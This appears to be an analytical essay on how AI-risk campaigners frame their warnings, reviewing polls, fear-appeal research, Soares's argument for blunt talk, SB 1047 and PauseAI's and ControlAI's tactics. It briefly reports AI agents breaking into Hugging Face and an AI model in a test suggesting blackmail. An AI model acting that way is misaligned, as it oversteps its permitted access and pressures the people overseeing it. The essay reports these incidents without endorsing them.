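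All of these experiments measured immediate reactions, so they can't show the effect of two decades of saying "climate change". They do suggest that a new name for AI risk is unlikely to transform public support, and that a campaign loses familiarity each time it switches terms. They also show why it is worth reporting results by party, since Luntz's advice looked harmless on average but was wrong about Republicans.

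### Did the incidents of 2026 move opinion?

Before the summer of 2026, some analysts expected that only a crisis would make AI a prominent political issue. A discussion in The Argument compared AI with abortion, where polls didn't show how much ending *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and AI company employees and executives issued their warnings in September.

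To find out whether these events changed opinion, researchers need surveys that asked the same question shortly before and shortly after them, and few exist. Pew ran its annual survey in June, too early to measure the effect of either event. YouGov (2026) found in the spring that 54% of Americans felt cautious about advances in AI, almost the same as the 53% in a late 2024 survey reported by MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. The YouGov result is useful as a baseline only if someone asks the question again.

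Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race has a longer record:

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |

The first two figures come from YouGov (2023), which asked over 20,000 people in April and about 2,000 in November. The third comes from MarketingProfs, whose question had nearly the same wording, and the last comes from the YouGov poll that the Future of Life Institute cited. The April poll took place days after a widely publicised open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development. Without an earlier poll, we can't tell whether the publicity had raised concern, but concern was about 10 points lower 20 months later.

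The decline is consistent with the crying wolf charge, but it could also have happened because people stopped hearing about the subject, and the polls can't distinguish between these explanations.

Concern has since recovered, but only among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published around September 2026, concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). Earlier warnings evidently haven't stopped liberals from responding to new ones. But the comparison spans three years, so we can't tell from it how much of the rise happened after July. An earlier YouGov survey found Democrats more worried than Republicans that some technology would end humanity (46% against 37%).

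The polls are therefore consistent with the incidents having raised concern, but don't prove that they did. The break-in alone probably changed few minds at first, given that most of Engagious' participants in August hadn't heard of it. By September, its effect would be hard to separate from the effects of the executives' warnings, Trump's replies and the midterm campaign. It is too early to know how long any effect will last.

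An earlier rise in concern about AI did last. In Pew's data, concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT was spreading, and the national figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2024. This general unease may have lasted while the fear of extinction faded because people could use ChatGPT every day, whereas most will only ever read about an escaped AI agent.

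There is even less evidence from Britain. The headline of YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* suggests that concern rose around the time of the September warnings, but enthusiasm had already been falling for years. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) reports that the share of Britons who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026.

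### A plan for monitoring a term

An organisation that expects to use a term for years should start tracking it before the next incident. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on AI opinion are rare, and that two of the few useful series, both from YouGov, are updated only twice a year. The organisation can reuse questions from these series and from Pew, which gives it several years of earlier results to compare with, and add its own questions about the term.

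The following six questions would fit in a short survey every three months:

1. What are the most important issues facing the country? (open, and asked first)
2. What does the phrase "loss of control of AI" bring to mind? (open, before any definition)
3. How concerned are you that people will be unable to shut down or direct powerful AI systems?
4. Do you support requiring safety tests before companies release such systems?
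5. Are people who warn about the dangers of AI exaggerating, about right or not worried enough?
6. Do you associate the phrase "loss of control of AI" more with Democrats, Republicans, both or neither?

The wording, order and survey method must stay the same, even if someone later thinks of a better question. New questions can go at the end.

With 1,000 people per survey, a national percentage has to change by more than about 4 points to stand out from chance. With 350 supporters of each party, the threshold is about 7 points for a change within one party and about 10 for a change in the gap between the parties. Quarterly results by party will therefore fluctuate by chance, so it is safer to combine a year's surveys before deciding that a term has become partisan.

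After a major incident, the campaign should repeat the survey within a week, then after four and twelve weeks, and ask whether people have heard of the incident. The last regular survey provides a baseline at most three months old. Asking about a worry unrelated to AI, such as crime, also helps. If that worry rises as much as worry about AI, people may have become more anxious in general.

Tracking alone can't tell a worn-out term from an issue that people have stopped caring about. For that, the campaign should run an experiment once a year in which half the participants read a plain description of the danger and the other half read the same description with the term added. In this invented example, both groups then say whether they support safety tests:

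| | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 60% | 61% |
| Description plus "loss of control" | 66% | 61% |

The term has lost its 6-point advantage while support for the policy has held steady, so the term has worn out. If both rows had fallen by 6 points, the issue itself would be losing support, and a new name probably wouldn't help. Detecting the loss of a 6-point advantage requires about 2,100 people per group each year, which is why this part of the plan isn't quarterly.

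The quarterly answers can reveal problems with a term earlier. One bad sign is that more people recognise the term but fewer explain it correctly. Another is that people increasingly link it to one party. A third is that more people say the warnings are exaggerated while their concern about the danger itself stays the same. One bad survey is not enough reason to abandon a term. A replacement would start out unfamiliar, as "climate emergency" did, so the campaign should test it against the old term and switch only if it does better among the people the campaign needs.

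## Deciding how alarming to be

A campaign also has to decide how frightening its message should be. It can warn that AI might kill everyone, talk about smaller dangers such as lost jobs, or start with the smaller dangers and work up. Even advocates who think AI could cause human extinction disagree about which approach wins the most support.

### The case for blunt warnings

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks most advocates are too timid. He argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners take their cue from the speaker. They treat worrying about extinction as shameful if the advocate seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take the threat seriously if she presents it as obvious and serious. He uses "courage" to mean saying what you believe, and he accepts that an arrogant tone can cause a backlash.

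In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares gives four reasons, shared by his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky, against leading with lesser worries. First, hiding your main concern is dishonest, and people notice when an argument doesn't quite make sense. Second, it's unnecessary, because politicians respond better to frank talk about superintelligence than to talk about deepfakes. Third, laws against deepfakes or AI-assisted terrorism wouldn't stop companies from building superintelligence. Fourth, there may not be time to persuade people in stages. Since a popular campaign for the wrong law does little good, the last two reasons would still count if blunt talk persuaded fewer people.

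Most of Soares's evidence that bluntness persuades comes from people who read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before publication. He recalls that of the seven national security professionals he approached, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He and Yudkowsky also reached people such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry through distant personal connections, and most of them endorsed the book.

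Soares acknowledges some of the selection bias. Few celebrities answered his unsolicited emails, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. He also lost track of his attempts, so nobody can calculate what share succeeded.

The main problem is that nobody gave similar readers a milder book for comparison, and better records wouldn't fix that. The endorsers may have liked the argument despite its bluntness, or already shared the worry. The qualified statement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but wanted precautions anyway. Anyone who reads the whole book also gets far more argument than a voter who sees only its title.

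Soares also describes a dinner with an elected official where the other guests' boldest remark was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that they were much more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, and that the process could start within three years. The guests had no need to soften their message, but the official already held this view, so the story doesn't show that blunt talk changes minds.

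### A defeat that both sides counted as support

Soares's dispute with a friend over a Californian bill shows how hard it is to learn from a single political outcome. The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to follow safety plans and be able to shut their models down. Soares thought it amounted to little more than annual safety reports, and had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and include stronger rules. Legislators weakened the bill instead, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

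The friend, who had helped draft the bill, concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and that a milder version might have become law. Soares thought it had been too timid, because asking for annual reports looked suspicious if the bill's supporters really thought everyone might die.

Suppose the friend's theory implied a 60% chance that the bill would fail because it asked for too much, and Soares's theory implied a 60% chance that it would fail because it obscured its purpose. The veto was then equally likely under both theories, so it shouldn't have made anyone more confident in either. Soares acknowledges that the defeat wasn't evidence for one view over the other.

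Soares looked for better evidence in what politicians said. Senator Ted Cruz had warned that regulation would put the US behind China, and JD Vance that it would protect established companies from new competitors. Soares took this to mean that politicians hadn't understood that the bill was about extinction. But neither Cruz nor Vance had a vote on a Californian bill. Governor Newsom said he objected because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. Neither milder rules nor franker talk of extinction would have addressed that objection, though he may have had other reasons.

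Soares also advised using both a more frightening justification and stronger rules, and a test should separate the effects of the two. In September 2025 Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. That somewhat supports the friend's view that modest rules pass more easily. But it doesn't support hiding the danger, because SB 53 openly mentions catastrophic risks, including AI models that evade their developers' control. AI had also advanced by then, which may have made legislators more willing to act.

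The two friends may not have disagreed much about votes. In a later online discussion, Soares recalled that he had expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass, but better for the public conversation and more useful if it did pass, though he warned that this could be hindsight. Advocates who want a law this year can reasonably choose a different message from those who want to change the debate.

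The book's endorsements slightly changed the friend's view of what people in Washington would accept. The friend still wasn't sure SB 1047 should have been bolder, because a message that works in 2025 might have failed in 2023.

An experiment could provide stronger evidence than either anecdote. Researchers could send each state legislator's office one of four briefings, chosen at random. Each briefing would propose either modest or strong rules and justify them by either the risk of extinction or more familiar harms. Researchers could then compare the share of offices in each group that ask for a meeting, to see whether the justification, the rules or the combination puts legislators off.

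### Does talk of death make people look away?

Contrary to Soares, the Seismic Foundation and its co-authors conclude that messages should avoid existential risk. The subject lost in their forced-choice test, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* also argues that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. A slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may catch people's attention, but the researchers expect most of the public to dismiss it.

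The argument about death relies on terror management theory, which holds that people cope with knowing they will die by clinging to their culture's values and protecting their self-esteem. In the classic experiment, some participants write about their own death while others write about something less disturbing. Later, everyone rates an essay that praises their country and one that criticises it. The theory predicts that people who wrote about death will favour the patriotic essay more strongly.

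Researchers have found it hard to reproduce this result. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) reports a replication in which 21 US laboratories tested more than 2,200 people. About half used a procedure that original authors had helped to develop, and the rest designed their own from the published description. Neither group found the effect. In the published analysis, the difference was 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17).

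Klein and colleagues don't claim that the effect isn't real. They collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's first election, and one of the original authors said they wouldn't have run the study then. But other researchers have also failed to find the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes experiments with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans, and *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports more failures.

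Publication bias may explain why the older literature looked so strong. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) combined 64 published and unpublished results on whether reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, but after various corrections for bias, the estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15.

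One part of the theory has better support. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had students in 11 countries write about death or dental pain, then complete word fragments such as "COFF_ _", which could become "coffin" or "coffee". Those who wrote about death produced, on average, 0.17 more death-related words out of a possible six. So a text can put death on people's minds. But death-related words were most common immediately after the writing task, which is evidence against the idea that people first push such thoughts away.

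Even if the theory were sound, it wouldn't clearly predict that warnings about AI fail. Warnings might lead people who already distrust technology companies to distrust them more and support regulation more strongly.

The Seismic paper also counts *The Day After* (1983) as a success in changing public opinion, which is awkward for its argument because the film showed a nuclear war killing huge numbers of people. The researchers reply that viewers had learned about Hiroshima, and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, familiarity mattered more than whether the film mentioned death. A campaign could therefore make AI catastrophe easier to picture instead of avoiding the subject.

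Some evidence suggests that concrete stories help. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which stories about AI's harms increased concern more when they featured identifiable victims than when they gave statistics. Participants rated the stories about individuals as more vivid. Extinction has no victims yet, so campaigners can't copy this method directly, but they can describe what an AI system did in a real incident and how a more capable one could do worse.

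### Fear works better with something to do

Research on fear appeals, which try to persuade by describing a threat, is more useful here than research on students writing about their own deaths. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. It compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a less frightening one or none. The more frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). That would be about 7 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25.

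Messages in 89 of the samples explicitly mentioned death. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from terror management theory about when such messages should do better or worse than others, and the data supported none of them.

Making a message more frightening doesn't necessarily make it more persuasive. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, highly frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (a difference of −0.05 standard deviations). The confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so extra fear could still help or hurt a fair amount.

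Fear appeals were more effective when they included a statement about efficacy, assuring people that they could take the recommended action or that it would work. Messages without such a statement still had a positive effect on average. The difference was unusually clear in Wong and Cappella's 2009 experiment with smokers, one of the studies in the analysis. A frightening message had practically no effect on people's intentions by itself (−0.01 standard deviations), but it had a large effect when the researchers added a message about efficacy (0.81).

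A campaign about AI risk can show people that they can act, as in "your senator votes on this bill on Tuesday, and calling her office takes two minutes." It can also explain how the law would work, as in "inspectors could stop a release until the company fixes the problem." Including this information tends to help, and a video only about the danger leaves it out.

The comparison with AI isn't perfect. Most fear appeals in this research told people how to protect themselves, for instance by giving up smoking or getting vaccinated. People can't protect themselves from superintelligence that way, and whether a call to a senator achieves anything depends on thousands of other people. *There is something to fear* (University of Illinois, 2015) covers experiments run between 1962 and 2014, and the participants were young, about 23 on average. The results also varied so much that the average effect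 of 0.29 doesn't reliably predict how well any single message will work.

Fear appeals were more effective at encouraging one-time actions than repeated ones, so they are more promising for a petition than for a movement that needs volunteers to keep turning up for years.

### Fear, hope and a mixture of both

A master's student at the University of Oxford directly tested fearful and hopeful messages about AI. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. The fear article described only the risks. The hope article emphasised promising work on reducing them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

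| Outcome | What she found |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk from AI | Highest after the fear article, then the mixed article, then the hope article |
| Support for a federal AI regulator | Higher than in the control group after all three; highest after the hope article, but the articles didn't differ significantly |
| Support for a six-month pause | The fear article had the strongest effect |
| Intention to read or talk about AI risk | Slightly higher than in the control group after the fear and hope articles |

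The fear article raised the share of people who gave existential risk from AI the highest rating, 7 out of 7, from 2% to 9%. It also cut the share who gave the lowest rating to a third of the control group's. But readers found it less credible, which partly offset its effect on perceived risk.

People who felt more afraid supported regulation more, but so did people who thought it would be effective or who found their article credible. The student thinks the hope article did well partly because it made regulation seem more effective, which fits the research on efficacy. But if the theory fully explained the results, the mixed article should have come first, because it combined a threat with a way to reduce it.

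With about 300 people per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between articles of about 0.23 standard deviations, and less than a 50% chance of detecting one smaller than about 0.16. It therefore gives equally weak support to the claim that hope is more persuasive than fear on regulation and to the claim that the two are equally persuasive.

The student also wrote only one article for each emotion. The three articles differed in their facts and arguments as well as their mood, so another frightening article might have been more credible than the hope article. The analysis of emotions is weaker still because she randomly assigned the articles but not the feelings, and people who already wanted a pause may have been quicker to feel afraid. She says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and she didn't survey people again later.

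Even so, a much larger experiment on climate change supports the general pattern that the best message depends on the outcome. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer to home strengthened beliefs the most, by 2.3%. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. Messages that aroused negative emotions increased people's willingness to share information on social media by 12.1%.

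None of the interventions increased the most effortful behaviour, a tedious task people could do to have trees planted, and several reduced it. An AI campaign that judged its videos by how often people shared them could easily choose the most frightening one without learning whether it led anyone to do more than share it.

### Starting with the harms people already feel

Some advocates would build a broad coalition around present harms and raise extinction later, or let efforts to prevent extinction benefit from the coalition's power. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for this approach. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will bring hundreds of people to a protest, while conversations about extinction among rich men in San Francisco won't. He attributes both these problems and the risk of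 extinction to a few investors and executives gathering enormous, unchecked power.

John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but thinks campaigners have to reach the subject by "side roads". He argues that people need more persuading that they can make a difference than that superintelligence is bad. This is close to what the fear-appeal research found about efficacy.

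The commentator Anton Leicht thinks this approach could fail even if it attracts many supporters. A coalition that takes up everyone's grievances may drop the issue of extinction risk when it negotiates a bill, and the policies that rally people, such as a halt to data centres, may be bad. He also fears that a badly run popular movement would waste the cause's main advantages, which are the credibility of its experts and the public's general support for regulation. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whichever organised groups take part will shape the result.

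The disagreement depends on how much support carries over from one harm to another. In an invented example, a campaign about jobs recruits 10,000 people, and 5% of them later write to Congress about superintelligence. A campaign about extinction recruits 1,000 people, and 60% of them write. The extinction campaign produces 600 letters and the jobs campaign 500. If 10% of the jobs campaign's recruits wrote, it would produce 1,000 letters.

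Nobody appears to have measured that percentage. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about jobs, extinction or an unrelated subject, then ask all of them to support a rule that addresses only loss of control, such as mandatory tests of whether a model resists shutdown. If the jobs message raised support for that rule, building support indirectly through concerns like jobs would look more promising. Engagious' dial tests can't settle this because every script began with present harms.

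### What PauseAI and ControlAI do

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, sets out rules for its speakers in its *Communication Strategy*. It forbids "tactical self-censorship". It argues that if every organisation hides how worried it is to protect its credibility, nobody will be left to tell the truth. But it also tells speakers to stress uncertainty and not to claim that AI *will* take over. It asks them to show their emotions, cite experts, acknowledge the harm that AI is already doing, and give people hope by pointing out that governments have banned dangerous technologies before.

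Much of the group's strategy fits the evidence. Past bans, such as the one on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, suggest that a ban on dangerous AI could work, and admitting uncertainty gives critics less to attack if nothing happens soon. The group also tells people there are "no adults in the room" and that they have to take responsibility themselves. That message could motivate some listeners and overwhelm others, and the published strategy cites no test of it.

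ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays popular video makers to reach people who would never visit its website. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that one such video drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel had drawn just over 8,000 in 2025 and 2026. These figures are good evidence that an established creator can provide an audience, but not that alarming content persuades, because views don't measure opinions and the creators already had large followings.

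One of ControlAI's video titles, "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", combines a threat with the promise that viewers can do something about it. Fear-appeal research supports that combination in general, but a title that sounds like clickbait may make the message somewhat less credible.

ControlAI has also lobbied politicians. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had publicly backed its statement, which cited warnings about extinction and called for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Their public support is better evidence than private praise. It shows that many politicians will sign a statement that mentions extinction, though a gentler one might have attracted more.

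### Do radicals help moderates?

One argument for having some groups speak more alarmingly than others is that the alarming groups make the rest look reasonable. Social scientists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested the effect of a radical flank in two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. People supported a moderate group more when they also read about a radical group in the same movement, because the moderate group seemed less radical by comparison.

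But radical *tactics*, such as destroying property, caused this effect, while radical demands did not. A group that peacefully asks governments to shut down AI companies has radical demands but ordinary tactics, so these experiments give little reason to expect that its slogans will help a group that asks for safety tests.

Radical tactics can also reduce support for the movements that use them, as Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found for extreme protests such as blocking traffic or vandalism. The benefit to moderates does not excuse violence, and some people already blame alarming messages for it. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. According to Transformer, the man police arrested had written about existential risk from AI and posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack, while an OpenAI executive blamed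 the rhetoric of "doomers".

We can't tell from one attack how often alarming messages lead to violence, or whether they do at all. Transformer points out that decades of dire climate warnings haven't led to many attacks on oil executives, and argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do. A campaign can still lower the risk by always giving people something lawful to do and never suggesting anything unlawful. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he had called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction". He said he regretted the wording.

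### May an advocate lead with a lesser worry?

A campaign shouldn't use a misleading message, even if it is the most persuasive one. Advocates disagree about whether this rules out talking about jobs or deepfakes when they are mainly worried about extinction.

Soares and PauseAI object to raising a lesser worry about AI, at least when it serves to hide the speaker's main one. Listeners want to know why someone is asking for their support, and a speaker who conceals her reason prevents them from judging it. She may also lead them to favour remedies she considers useless. If they find out later, they have good reason to distrust everything else she has told them.

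The other answer is that everyone chooses what to mention first. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking can start with the patient's cough, even if she is more worried about cancer. An advocate who sincerely cares about unemployment isn't lying when he raises it with a trade union. Sherman is open about raising other concerns, since he tells people that extinction is his primary one. And someone who thinks AI has a one in four chance of causing extinction would be dishonest to say "everyone dies".

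The second answer is better, with conditions. The advocate has to believe that the lesser harm is real and care about preventing it. Her policy has to address that harm, so she can't use deepfakes to justify a ban on superintelligence. And she shouldn't deny or play down her main worry, or let people think that jobs are her only reason. An organisation can meet the last condition by stating its main concern prominently on its website and whenever anyone asks.

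Soares's prediction that people will notice the concealment is a separate, factual claim. In laboratory studies, people who try to tell lies from truths without special aids are right only about 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, so his confidence looks excessive for a single conversation. But journalists and opponents can compare an organisation's statements over several years, and they have a motive to expose any mismatch. To measure how much exposure damages trust, researchers could show everyone the same message about jobs from an organisation, randomly tell half of them that its main concern is extinction, and compare how much each half trusts the organisation.

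Alarming messages must also be honest. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a video about an experiment in which an AI model suggested that it could resort to blackmail. The video did badly until its maker, Drew Spartz, changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". It then reached 10 million views. He had found a detail in the research paper to justify the word. The title is acceptable only if viewers end up understanding that the incident happened in a test and that nobody was in danger.

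Some people go further and argue that campaigners should shock the public first and add the nuances later, because careful statements get no attention. That plan requires people to believe something false for a while, and it exposes campaigners to accusations of raising a false alarm when they add the nuances.

### Choosing by audience, goal and time

The table applies to advocates who believe every claim in their message. "Experiment" means that researchers randomly assigned people to messages about AI, "related evidence" means experiments on other topics, and "weak evidence" covers tests without a control group. "Judgement" means that no test supports the entry.

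| Audience | Goal | Time horizon | How alarming to be | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Make AI catastrophe seem possible | Same day | Describe the catastrophe plainly | Experiment |
| General public | Support for a pause | Same day | Concentrate on the danger | Experiment, but only one, with one article per emotion |
| General public | Support for regulation | Same day | Describe the danger and explain how the rules would reduce it | Experiment for warning people at all; related evidence for explaining the remedy |
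| General public | Support for regulation | Months | The same, with a follow-up survey before spending heavily | Judgement |
| General public | A message that people prefer to others | Same day | Talk about jobs or children | Forced choice, which measures preference and not persuasion |
| Conservatives who doubt catastrophic risks | Make the risks plausible | Same day | Describe a documented incident instead of quoting AI executives | Weak evidence |
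| Existing supporters | Signatures or calls | Same day | Spend little time on the danger and help them plan the action | Related evidence |
| Legislators | A vote on a particular bill | Months | State the real concern calmly and show how the bill addresses it | Judgement, with some anecdotes in favour |
| Unions and parents' groups | A lasting coalition | Years | Lead with the shared harm and be open about extinction | Judgement |
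| Journalists and experts | Credibility | Years | Give probabilities and say what would change your mind | Judgement; related evidence from weather warnings |
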